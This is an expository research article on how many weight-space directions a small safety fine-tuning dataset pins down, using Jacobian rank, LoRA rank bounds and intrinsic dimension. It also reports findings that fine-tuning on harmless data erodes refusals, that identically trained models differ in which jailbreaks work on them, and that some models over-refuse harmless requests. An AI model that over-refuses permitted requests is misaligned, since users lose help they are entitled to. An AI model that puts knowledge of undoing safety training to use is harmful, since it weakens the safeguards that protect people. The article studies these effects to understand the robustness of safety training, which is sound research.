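# How many directions in weight space a small safety fine-tuning dataset pins down

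## Background: weights, fine-tuning and small safety datasets

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the function. Current models have from about a billion to more than a trillion weights. Developers first set the weights by pretraining the model to predict very large amounts of text, then train it further on smaller, hand-picked sets of examples. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this further training that aims to make the model decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

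A safety fine-tuning dataset may hold only a few hundred requests and refusals, while the model may have eight billion weights. A system of equations with far more unknowns than equations usually has many solutions, so one would expect a few hundred examples to leave most of the weights' possible settings open. How much they leave open, and whether that explains the known weaknesses of safety training, depends on what one counts.

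### Weight space and fine-tuning

Each point in weight space is one complete setting of a model's weights. The space has one dimension per weight, so it is a plane for a model with two weights and has eight billion dimensions for a model with eight billion. The same geometry holds in both. A direction is a way of changing all the weights together in fixed proportions.

A simple model has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and returns $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ for the input $(x_1, x_2)$. Its training set has one example, with input (1, 1) and target output 2. The loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the targets. Here it is the squared error, $L = (w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$, which is 4 when both weights are 0. The gradient lists the slope of the loss for each weight and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. At this starting point it is (−4, −4), so training moves the weights in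 the opposite direction. With a learning rate (the factor that scales the step) of 0.25, one step moves the weights to (1, 1) and reduces the loss to 0.

Every other point on the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ fits the training example equally well. Moving from (1, 1) along the direction (1, −1) to (2, 0) leaves the output on the training input at 2, but changes the output on the input (1, 0) from 1 to 2 and on (1, −1) from 0 to 2. Moving along the direction (1, 1) immediately raises the training loss.

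In a real model, pinned and free directions are harder to separate because almost any change to the weights alters the loss a little, so the definitions need thresholds. A direction is pinned if a step of stated size along it raises the loss on the safety data by more than a stated tolerance, and free otherwise. In the two-weight model, a step of length 0.1 along (1, 1) raises the loss by 0.02, so that direction is pinned at a tolerance of 0.01 and free at 0.05. A count of pinned directions therefore means very little without the step size and tolerance.

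Fine-tuning is the same procedure with the already trained weights as its starting point, and the update is the difference between the weights after and before. For language models the loss is usually

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for a request, $y$ for the wanted response and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to that response. The loss falls as the wanted response becomes more probable. It can take very few steps: Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, passed 256 safety examples through models of seven and eight billion weights five times, in batches of 20, which comes to about 65 steps in all.

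Supervised fine-tuning uses this loss directly to make a supplied response more probable. Preference fine-tuning takes two ranked responses to the same request and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a widely used method for this. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of fully open language models, describes a recipe that applies all three in that order.

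### Rank, singular values and LoRA

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent input-output patterns needed to write it exactly. Compare

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 2.05 & 1.95 \\ 1.95 & 2.05 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix on the left has rank 1 because both of its outputs are twice the sum of its two inputs. The matrix on the right has rank 2 because its outputs also depend very slightly on the difference between the inputs.

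The singular value decomposition makes "very slightly" precise. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, $M = \sum_i s_i u_i v_i^\top$, in which $v_i$ is an input pattern, $u_i$ the output pattern that it produces, and the singular value $s_i$ the strength of the link. For the right-hand matrix,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.05 & 1.95 \\ 1.95 & 2.05 \end{pmatrix} = 4 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 0.1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

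The exact rank is 2, but one piece makes up nearly the whole matrix. Anyone who calls an update "low rank" therefore has to say how small a piece they would drop. *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) both study safety training by subtracting the base model's weights from the aligned model's and decomposing the difference, matrix by matrix.

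LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fixes the rank in advance. It leaves the original matrix $W$ as it is, learns two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and adds their product:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has $d_{out}$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns, then $B$ has $d_{out}$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns, and the change $BA$ can have rank $r$ at most. The number of trainable parameters falls from $d_{in}d_{out}$ to $r(d_{in}+d_{out})$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 that means 8,192 numbers at rank 1 in place of 16.8 million. (Implementations usually also multiply $BA$ by a constant, $\alpha/r$, which keeps the best learning rate about the same from one rank to another.)

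The restriction reduces performance surprisingly little. In *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized supervised datasets, and in reinforcement learning on mathematics it did so even at rank 1. But a low-rank update can still have many parameters. With rank 1 in every matrix, LoRA trains three million numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-weight model from Meta.

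### What a safety dataset contains

In supervised safety training, an example is a harmful request paired with a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) divides the refusal into a stock apology and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim trained Llama-3.1-8B on 256 safety examples mixed with 1,024 general ones. When the refusals had both parts, the model complied with 2% of the harmful requests in one test set, but with only 39% of harmless questions that sound dangerous. When they had the rationale alone, it still complied with 2% of those harmful requests, and with 71% of the harmless questions. On another set of harmful requests, compliance was slightly higher with the rationale alone than with both parts, at 6% against 2%. Preference datasets contain ranked answers instead of a single target answer.

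The smallest safety dataset on record, from *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), is a single exchange in which a user asks how to get past system security checks and the assistant apologises and declines. Zhang, He and colleagues used it to repair models that had lost some or all of the effect of earlier safety training, after a selection algorithm picked it from a pool of 256. Sets of a few hundred examples are common in research. Guo and colleagues also built a larger set of about 10,000 harmful prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o. For reinforcement learning on a four-billion-weight model, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists 13,700 samples for the mode in which the model reasons before answering and 6,700 for the mode in which it does not. Perin and colleagues ran preference training on between 22,500 and 65,600 examples.

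Complete recipes for released models use more safety examples. *Olmo 3* reports 89,642 safety prompts in the supervised stage of its seven-billion-weight reasoning model, about 4% of the total, and 11,881 out of 200,000 in the preference stage. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) released a much larger corpus of 1.8 million prompts, harmful and benign, in 44 languages. They built it from 2,500 English prompts by translating templates and substituting phrases, so it contains far fewer independent examples than rows.

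The usual measure of the result is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{a judge rates the response to } x \text{ unsafe}\right],$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of test requests and the judge is normally another language model. Lower is safer. Figures from different papers are only loosely comparable, since the requests and the judges differ. Perin and colleagues, for instance, score 100 requests from a set named AdvBench, so that one request moves the rate by a full point, while Zhang and colleagues use 330 from another set, HEx-PHI. A model can also reach a low rate by refusing too much: in the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B complied with under 1% of harmful requests and turned down 32% of harmless ones built on the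 same templates.

### The argument about small datasets

The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (2025) points out that most alignment techniques shape the training data, and so affect how a model generalises only indirectly. A more specific worry arises when the dataset is small relative to the model. The argument is that such a dataset imposes few constraints on the weights, and so leaves most directions in weight space free. Changing the weights along those directions would change what the model does on unfamiliar inputs, so safety training on little data would cover little and be easy to undo. Each step has some support, but none is secure as stated.

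A small safety dataset seems to impose few constraints compared with the number of weights in a model. Thinking Machines made a similar point about information, saying that it seems wasteful to use a terabit of weights to represent an update from a megabit or a gigabit of data. A refusal thirty tokens long sets a target at each of thirty positions, so 256 such refusals impose at least several thousand requirements. That is still far fewer than eight billion weights. Subtracting the requirements from the weights leaves most directions free, provided that the tolerance stays fixed and both numbers count the same kind of thing.

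It is less clear whether free directions affect behaviour. In the two-weight model, the free direction changed the output on new inputs, but a direction can also be free because it changes nothing on any input, and a large network may have many of those. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) provides some evidence that safety data leave real behaviour undetermined. The study gave the same further training, with 866,138 supervised examples and 378,301 preference pairs, to base models pretrained with different random seeds. The resulting models were vulnerable to different jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a refusal. The shared data therefore did not fully determine which jailbreaks would work on a model. The experiment does not trace the differences to particular free directions, because the models already differed before the shared training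 began.

Coverage is the range of inputs on which safety training secures the intended behaviour. Gaps in coverage are common but not inevitable, and translation is a simple test for them. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct complied with none of 200 harmful requests in English but with 13.7% of their translations into other languages, as the argument predicts. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct showed the opposite pattern, complying with 13.0% in English and 5.3% in translation, and Qwen3.5-27B complied with at most 0.5% in both cases.

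The claim that safety training is easily undone has the most striking evidence but the weakest link to the number of directions. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of safety-trained Llama models on 100 harmless examples of general instructions. The attack success rate rose from 0 to 85.7% for the model trained on 256 safety examples and to 59.6% for the one trained on about 10,000. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) attributes such reversals to the relative size of the datasets. When later training changes a model, the model tends to keep what it learned from the vast pretraining data and lose what it learned from the small alignment set. The results of Perin and colleagues fit that account. After later training on mathematics problems, their model with 22,500 alignment examples had an attack success rate of 33%, and the one with 65,600 had a rate of 15%.

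If safety depends on only a few directions, however, a random later update should barely affect it. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that when safety depends on $d$ directions out of $n$, about $d/n$ of a random update's squared length lies along those directions. With 100 sensitive directions in eight billion, that is one part in 80 million, so harmless fine-tuning would almost never damage safety if its updates were random. Since it does damage safety, later updates cannot be random with respect to safety, and Springer and colleagues argue that the curvature of the new task's loss steers training towards the sensitive directions. A small number of pinned directions therefore makes safety fragile only if something steers later training towards them. The damage can also sometimes be reversed, as ten safety examples brought the attack success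 rate back to 0 in the models that Guo and colleagues had broken with 100 harmless ones.

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "few", which researchers apply to at least four different quantities. The first is the number of constraints, the separate requirements that the examples place on the model's outputs. The second is the smallest number of trainable parameters with which fine-tuning still succeeds, which is the idea behind intrinsic dimension. The third is the rank of the update, the number of input-output patterns in the change that training made to each matrix. The fourth is the number of sensitive directions, those along which a small step noticeably alters safe behaviour. Researchers usually look for these with the Fisher information matrix.

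These counts give different numbers for the same model and data. A rank-1 LoRA of Llama-3.1-8B changes each matrix by a single pattern but has three million trainable parameters, and both figures stay the same whether the dataset holds one refusal or ten thousand. An argument that uses one count to claim that few directions are pinned down and another to claim that the rest are free can be wrong even if every figure is correct.

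## Counting the constraints a dataset imposes

To count constraints, we first choose which model outputs the safety data should fix. For the same hundred refusals, the list of outputs can have a hundred entries or several hundred million. We then use ordinary calculus to work out how many directions in weight space those outputs pin down.

### The Jacobian and its null space

Write $P$ for the number of weights, $N$ for the number of training examples and $K$ for the number of outputs that matter on each example. For a small enough change $\delta$ to the weights $\theta_0$, the outputs change almost in proportion to it:

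$$f(\theta_0+\delta;\,x) \approx f(\theta_0;\,x) + J(x)\,\delta.$$

Here $J(x)$ is a table with $K$ rows and $P$ columns, and each entry is the rate at which one output changes with one weight. Stacking the tables for all $N$ examples gives the Jacobian of the dataset, $J$, which has $NK$ rows. A matrix cannot have a higher rank than its number of rows, so

$$\operatorname{rank} J \le NK \quad\text{and}\quad \dim \operatorname{null}(J) = P - \operatorname{rank} J \ge P - NK.$$

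The null space, $\operatorname{null}(J)$, contains the weight changes that $J$ sends to zero. A step inside it leaves all the counted outputs on the training data unchanged to first order. Any remaining change shrinks with the square of the step size, so halving the step cuts the change to about a quarter.

In the earlier two-weight model, whose one training input is (1, 1), the Jacobian is the row (1, 1). Its rank is 1 and its null space is the line along (1, −1). These results are exact because the output is linear in the weights.

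A model that returns the product $w_1w_2$ behaves more like a neural network. Let the target be 1 and the weights start at (1, 1). The Jacobian is again (1, 1), so (1, −1) is a free direction, but only for short steps. Moving to (1.1, 0.9) gives an output of 0.99 and a squared error of 0.0001, while moving to (1.5, 0.5) gives 0.75 and an error of 0.0625. The error grows because the solutions lie on the curve $w_1w_2 = 1$, which runs through (2, 0.5) and (4, 0.25), and the straight line moves away from it. The set of solutions still has one dimension, as the count predicts.

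Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved a general version of this for networks that depend smoothly on their weights, have more weights than data points and train on squared error. The weight settings with zero loss, if any exist, form a smooth curved surface of dimension $P - N$, or $P - NK$ with $K$ outputs per example, though the data may first need an arbitrarily small adjustment. Each requirement removes one dimension, just as the equation $w_1w_2 = 1$ reduces a plane to a curve. Sard's theorem ensures that the requirements are independent at the solutions for almost every choice of targets.

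Counting constraints does not establish that solutions exist. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) proves that they do for networks whose last hidden layer is wider than the number of data points, and suggests that much narrower networks have them too. A language model's usual loss reaches zero only if every target token has a probability of exactly 1, which finite weights never produce. But we can instead consider the nearby weights that give the same training outputs as the fine-tuned model. If $J$ has full rank at the fine-tuned weights, the same argument shows that these weights form a surface of dimension $P - NK$.

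### One hundred refusals, three counts

For example, a dataset might have 100 refusals of 30 tokens each, and the model might have eight billion weights and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, roughly like Llama-3.1-8B. At the coarsest level, the data require the model to refuse each request. One number per example captures that, such as the log-odds of refusing rather than complying, so $NK = 100$.

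The training loss is a stricter criterion because it depends on 100 × 30 = 3,000 probabilities, one for the target token at each position. Fixing every logit is the strictest. Logits are the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities, and each position has one for every token in the vocabulary, which makes 3,000 × 128,000, or 384 million.

| What must stay the same | Constraints | Free directions, at least | Pinned share, at most |
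|---|---|---|---|
| One refuse-or-comply decision per example | 100 | 7,999,999,900 | 0.00000125% |
| One target-token probability per position | 3,000 | 7,999,997,000 | 0.0000375% |
| Every logit at every position | 384,000,000 | 7,616,000,000 | 4.8% |

At least 95% of the directions are free to first order under all three counts, but the largest count of pinned directions is almost four million times the smallest.

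The largest count also depends on which weights are trainable. Llama-3.1-8B computes its logits by multiplying a list of 4,096 numbers by an output matrix that has one row per vocabulary token. If training leaves that matrix fixed, the logits at one position can change in only 4,096 independent ways, and the largest count falls from 384 million to about 12.3 million.

Which count matters depends on the tolerance. The singular values of the Jacobian make the connection: a step of length $s$ along its $i$-th input pattern changes the outputs by $s\sigma_i$ in total, where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value. If the loss is squared error and starts at zero, the step raises it by $s^2\sigma_i^2$. The number of pinned directions at tolerance $\tau$ is then

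$$n(s,\tau) = \#\{\,i : s^2\sigma_i^2 > \tau\,\}.$$

In the two-weight model the only singular value is $\sqrt{2}$, so a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.02, the figure in the background section. At zero tolerance the formula gives the rank of $J$, and a larger tolerance can only lower it. $NK$ is therefore a ceiling on the number of pinned directions and never an estimate of it. (For other losses the curvature supplies a graded count of the same kind.)

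A developer may care only that the model keeps refusing. If a refusal is 50 times as likely as compliance, a step that lowers the ratio to 40 is acceptable. The requirement is then an inequality that the model satisfies by a wide margin, and a hundred such inequalities may not pin down any direction when the step size is small. A developer who wants to preserve the wording needs the count of 3,000. The logit count is relevant when the training objective compares whole distributions, as in distillation, where one model learns to reproduce another's probabilities. The loss in ordinary supervised safety training depends only on the target-token probabilities, so moving probability between the other tokens does not change it.

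Even 100 and 3,000 are probably too high, because similar refusals impose similar requirements. If two rows of the Jacobian are proportional, the second adds nothing to the rank. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, built the matrix for the coarsest count, in which each row is the gradient of the loss on the refusal of one harmful request. In three models with 7 to 13 billion weights, the ten strongest directions from 200 such rows contained between 82% and 89% of the squared length of the average gradient on 200 other harmful requests.

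That is strong evidence of a shared component, but it does not reduce 200 constraints to ten. Averaging cancels much of what distinguishes individual requests, so the average gradient lies closer to the shared directions than a typical single gradient does. The rows also cover only the trainable parameters, here LoRA matrices in some of the layers.

Zhang and colleagues compared the gradient from one general refusal with the average gradient over all 256 examples in their pool. Across four models and three choices of refusal, the overlap was between 0.75 and 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. They conclude that different refusals push a model in almost the same direction. However, their measure covers only the output patterns of the gradients in each weight matrix, not the input patterns, so two gradients could have a high overlap score and still point in quite different directions in weight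 space. There is real redundancy among refusals, but neither result gives the number of constraints that remain after accounting for it.

### From constraints to a low-rank solution

A large null space has a consequence for the rank of the update. Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime Has No Spurious Local Minima*, assume that the linear approximation holds throughout fine-tuning (the "NTK regime", after the neural tangent kernel, a matrix of inner products between gradients). They also assume that the loss is convex in the model's outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, and that some update minimises it. A little weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is enough to guarantee the last of these. Under those conditions full fine-tuning has an optimal solution whose rank $r$ satisfies

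$$\frac{r(r+1)}{2} \le KN.$$

The size of the model does not appear in the bound. If fine-tuning changes several matrices, the same $r$ limits the rank of the change to each of them.

The proof counts dimensions. It embeds any optimal $m \times n$ update $\delta$ as a block of a larger symmetric $(m+n) \times (m+n)$ matrix $Z$. This matrix must be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. If $Z$ has rank $r$, it is built from $r$ patterns. The symmetric matrices that can be built from the same patterns form a space of $r(r+1)/2$ dimensions, the number of independent entries in a symmetric $r \times r$ matrix.

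The training outputs depend on $Z$ through only $KN$ numbers. So if $r(r+1)/2$ is larger than $KN$, there are more ways to vary $Z$ than there are numbers to hold fixed, and at least one variation changes none of them. Moving $Z$ along this variation leaves the fit unchanged. The weight-decay penalty also stays constant, because it is linear in $Z$. If it rose in one direction, it would fall in the other, and $Z$ could not have been optimal. Far enough along, in one direction or the other, an eigenvalue reaches zero and the rank drops. Repeating this step lowers the rank until $r(r+1)/2$ no longer exceeds $KN$.

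Jang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a two-by-two update and one training example:

$$\delta = \begin{pmatrix} w & x \\ y & z \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L(\delta) = (x+y)^2.$$

Every matrix with $y = -x$ is a perfect solution, whatever $w$ and $z$ are, so three of the four dimensions are free. Among the solutions are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

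of which the left-hand one has rank 1 and the right-hand one rank 2. With $KN = 1$ the theorem promises a solution of rank 1 at most, and there are plenty. More data can remove them. In another of their examples three data points require $w = 1$, $z = 4$ and $x + y = 0$. The determinant is then $4 + x^2$, which is never zero, so every solution has rank 2. The bound for $KN = 3$ is also 2.

For the hundred refusals, the outputs in the linear approximation can be the log-odds of refusal or of each target token. With 100 constraints, the theorem guarantees a solution of rank 13 or less, since 13 × 14/2 = 91 and 14 × 15/2 = 105. With 3,000 constraints, the bound is 76, since 76 × 77/2 = 2,926 and 77 × 78/2 = 3,003. With 384 million, it is 27,712, which is useless because no weight matrix in Llama-3.1-8B can have a rank above 4,096. Fixing the output matrix still leaves 12.3 million constraints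 and a bound of 4,956, which is also too high to be useful.

A second theorem addresses whether training can find such a solution. LoRA multiplies two trainable matrices together, which can create spurious local minima, points where no small step reduces the loss although a better solution exists elsewhere. Jang and colleagues prove that there are none when $r(r+1)/2$ is greater than $KN$, which requires a rank of at least 14 for 100 constraints and at least 77 for 3,000. The proof needs a random term in the loss, which can be arbitrarily small. Ordinary LoRA training has no such term, so strictly speaking the theorem does not cover it, and Jang and colleagues claim only that spurious minima are absent "generically".

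The language experiments used 32 examples with two labels each, so $KN = 64$ and the theorem applies from rank 11. The model was RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million weights. LoRA reached the same training loss as full fine-tuning on all six tasks, though lower ranks took longer. The experiments trained a linear approximation of the model, so they support the theorem but don't show that real fine-tuning is linear.

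Rank 14 or 77 is not a minimum requirement either. Thinking Machines needed only rank 1 in reinforcement learning, and in Llama-3.1-8B even rank-1 LoRA has a thousand trainable parameters for each of the 3,000 constraints. The theorem has to cover the least favourable gradients, like those in the three-point example, and does not use the size of the matrices.

The first theorem guarantees that at least one low-rank solution exists, because the data leave so much free. It does not imply that safety training changes a model in only a few ways. Without a penalty, adding any element of the null space to that solution gives another that fits the training data equally well in the linear approximation, and most of these solutions have high rank.

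In *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025) show how much the rank of weight updates can vary on a single dataset. They fully fine-tuned the 768-by-768 query and value matrices of RoBERTa-base to classify the sentiment of film reviews. With no penalty on the update, the highest rank among the updates was 749. Penalizing the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) reduced it to 107 with a penalty of 0.001, to 5 with 0.005, and to 1 with 0.1. A strong penalty gives up some fit to the data, so these are not all equally good solutions. Even so, the examples were the same in every run, so the solution training reaches depends on its inductive bias as well as on the data.

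### How well the linear approximation holds

*Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) explains that the linear approximation is proven only for infinitely wide networks that start from random weights and train on squared error, and that the support for pretrained language models is empirical. The most detailed test is in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* by Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022). They say that fine-tuning shows "kernel behavior" if the outputs change as the first-order formula predicts and the gradients stay roughly the same during training.

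Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per label and a prompt that turned each task into filling in a missing word. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour. The criteria were fairly generous, with thresholds chosen by hand. Fine-tuning counted as linear if the linear model achieved at least half the improvement of real fine-tuning.

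The gap between the linear approximation and fine-tuning varied widely by task. For film-review sentiment with 64 examples per label, a classifier built using only the gradients at the start of fine-tuning reached 89.2% accuracy, against 89.7% for fine-tuning. For sorting questions by type with 16 examples per label, the classifier reached 56.0% and fine-tuning reached 80.3%. Malladi and colleagues attribute the failures to poor prompts. Their theory predicts linear behaviour when the pretrained model can almost do the task already, because fine-tuning then has little to change, and the prompt for question types was only a colon. By that reasoning, restoring refusals in a chat model that has recently lost them should be closer to linear than teaching a base model to refuse, though classification results cannot confirm this.

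A model that stays near its starting weights should also stay near its linear approximation. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values. They proved a bound on the gap between the model and its linear approximation, for squared error and plain gradient descent, and measured the gap with LoRA on RoBERTa-base. On film reviews, weakening the penalty from 50 to 0.1 raised the gap from 1.71 to 3.40. With no penalty, the weights moved furthest but the gap fell to 2.79, so distance from the starting weights is only a rough guide to the gap. The strongest penalty also lowered accuracy by about two points compared with no penalty.

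The first-order approximation looks more accurate in measurements on larger models. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports errors of 0.007 to 0.018 for DeepSeek-LLM-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two simple tasks, and calls them negligible. Such checks involve only small changes to the weights. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025), for example, examines changes of 0.05% to 0.25% of the weights' overall size.

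Reinforcement learning can look linear in a different sense. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that when models train on problems with checkable answers, most weights and most token log-probabilities change almost linearly over training steps. This finding describes only the path that training took, so it provides no evidence about the other directions in weight space, which the Jacobian count also covers.

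The approximation is most likely to fail when training changes the model's internal features. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes language model fine-tuning as nearly linear but notes that linearised networks miss feature learning, the development of new internal representations. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this process over very long training runs. They pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules.

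The models soon almost stopped producing the deleted rules, but their internal representations of those rules began to deteriorate only after orders of magnitude more training. By then the models had long fitted the new data well, and accumulated noise in the updates was driving the change. Luo and colleagues explain the early phase with a linear model on fixed features, which suits short safety runs such as the 65-step runs by Guo and colleagues. In the late phase the features change while the loss on the fine-tuning data stays low, as one would expect if the weights were drifting along directions that those data don't constrain.

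If the linear approximation fails, the Jacobian count of free dimensions still holds at any single point in weight space, and Cooper's theorem extends it to curved sets of solutions. However, a long straight step in a free direction may no longer be harmless. The low-rank theorem is affected more, because its proof requires outputs that are linear in the update. Jang and colleagues used the number of constraints to derive the existence of a low-rank solution. Kim and colleagues analysed LoRA without the linearity assumption, but they had to assume that a low-rank solution exists and that the loss curves upwards around it among low-rank updates. In their estimates for RoBERTa-base, the curvature condition held for updates up to rank 32 and failed at rank 64.

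## How few trainable parameters are enough

The Jacobian gives only an upper bound on the number of pinned directions, because similar refusals can impose the same requirements on the weights. To estimate how many of these requirements are independent, an experimenter can let the weights change only within a small random subspace of weight space and enlarge it until training succeeds.

### The random-subspace method

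Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduced the method for networks trained from scratch. They wrote the weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Qz,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $Q$ is a random matrix with one row per weight and $d$ columns. Each column is a random direction in weight space, scaled to length 1. Both $\theta_0$ and $Q$ stay fixed, and training adjusts only the $d$ numbers in $z$, which all start at zero. Li and colleagues then repeated the training with larger and larger $d$. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ at which the network reaches a set share of the performance it gets when all its weights are trainable.

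The linear approximation shows why this number should match the number of constraints. Suppose the training outputs have to change by $r$. Since a weight change $\delta$ changes them by $J\delta$, training in the subspace has to solve

$$JQz = r.$$

If $J$ has rank $n$, this amounts to $n$ independent equations in $d$ unknowns. With a random $Q$, they almost certainly have a solution when $d$ is at least $n$, and for almost every $r$ they have none when $d$ is smaller. This threshold doesn't depend on the total number of weights.

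Li and colleagues checked this on a problem with 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100. The first group had to sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten constraints leave 990 free directions, and training in random subspaces first succeeded at $d = 10$.

For real networks, "Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" defines the intrinsic dimension as the smallest subspace dimension at which training reaches 90% of full performance. Requiring full performance gave erratic results, some nearly as high as the number of weights. A network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 dimensions to classify the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard image dataset. Across 20 such networks, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 but the intrinsic dimension by only 1.33, so nearly every added weight added a direction that the task left unconstrained.

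Their experiment with shuffled labels is more informative about what data require. A network with 959,610 weights needed about 750 dimensions for the real digits. When Li and colleagues assigned the labels of the 50,000 training images at random, so that the network could only memorise them, it needed 190,000. (The bar was accuracy on new images in one case and on the training images in the other, since nothing learned from random labels carries over to new images.)

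The Jacobian at the starting weights does not depend on the labels, so its rank cannot explain a difference of this size. The tolerance is a more likely explanation. With real labels, most of the required change $r$ probably lies along a few output patterns that many images share, and a network can reach 90% without getting the rest right. With random labels, the network has to correct each image separately. Some sharing still occurred, since memorising a tenth of the random labels took 18 parameters per label and memorising all of them took 3.8.

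Refusals are more like the real labels than the shuffled ones, because a single rule, declining harmful requests, accounts for most of them. Their intrinsic dimension should therefore be far below the number of target tokens.

### Why the threshold can differ from the number of constraints

The argument from equations assumes that the solutions form a flat set. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) covers the general case. It defines the intrinsic dimension of a solution set as the smallest $d$ for which a random flat subspace of dimension $d$ meets the set with probability one. For a flat set, this is the number of independent constraints. For a smooth curved set, it is at least that number and can be higher.

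Their example compares a plane with a sphere in three-dimensional space. One equation defines each, such as $x+y+z=1$ for the plane and $x^2+y^2+z^2=1$ for the sphere, and the Jacobian has rank 1 everywhere on both. A random line almost surely crosses the plane, so the plane has intrinsic dimension 1. A random line or plane can miss the sphere, and only the whole space is certain to meet it, so the sphere has intrinsic dimension 3. The intrinsic dimensions differ even though the ranks match because the success of a random subspace depends on the shape and extent of the entire solution set, while the Jacobian describes only the neighbourhood of one point.

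Araya and colleagues also prove that unlimited data need not impose unlimited constraints. They consider a network with one hidden layer of $M$ units that learns from infinitely many examples of a function which $R$ such units could compute. With $D$ inputs, where $D$ is at least 5, the intrinsic dimension satisfies

$$R(D-2)+M \;\le\; d_{\text{int}} \;\le\; R(D+1)+M.$$

A network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 1,200 weights has an intrinsic dimension between 116 and 122 when the target needs only two units. The intrinsic dimension depends on the complexity of the target, and once there are enough examples, adding more does not change it.

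A random direction may also reach a solution only far from the starting weights. In the two-weight model, starting at (0, 0), the direction (1, 1) reaches the solution line $w_1+w_2=2$ at (1, 1), but the direction (1, −0.9) reaches it only at (20, −18). In a space of many dimensions, almost every random direction is like the second one. With one constraint and eight billion weights, the distance to a solution along a random direction is typically about 90,000 times the shortest distance, a factor equal to the square root of the number of weights. This doesn't matter if the model is exactly linear, but a real network would leave the region where the linear approximation holds long before covering that distance, so it needs extra dimensions to keep the route short.

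Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, measured how the starting point and the target loss affect the threshold. They trained small image classifiers many times in random subspaces of each dimension $d$. As $d$ increased, training changed abruptly from almost always failing to almost always succeeding. A lower target loss raised this threshold. Training all the weights for 4 to 16 steps before restricting them to a subspace lowered it, at least when the target accuracy was high.

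For a loss shaped like a bowl, Larsen and colleagues derived a formula. Let $\lambda_i$ be the curvature of the bowl along direction $i$, $\epsilon$ the highest acceptable loss and $R$ the distance from the starting point to the bottom. The acceptable region extends $r_i = \sqrt{2\epsilon/\lambda_i}$ from the bottom along direction $i$, and the threshold is at most about

$$\sum_i \frac{R^2}{R^2 + r_i^2}.$$

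A direction adds almost 1 to the sum if the region is narrow along it, and almost 0 if the region is very wide. It adds exactly one half when $r_i = R$, which is when a step of length $R$ from the minimum raises the loss by $\epsilon$. The formula is therefore a smoothed count of pinned directions, with $R$ as the step size and $\epsilon$ as the tolerance.

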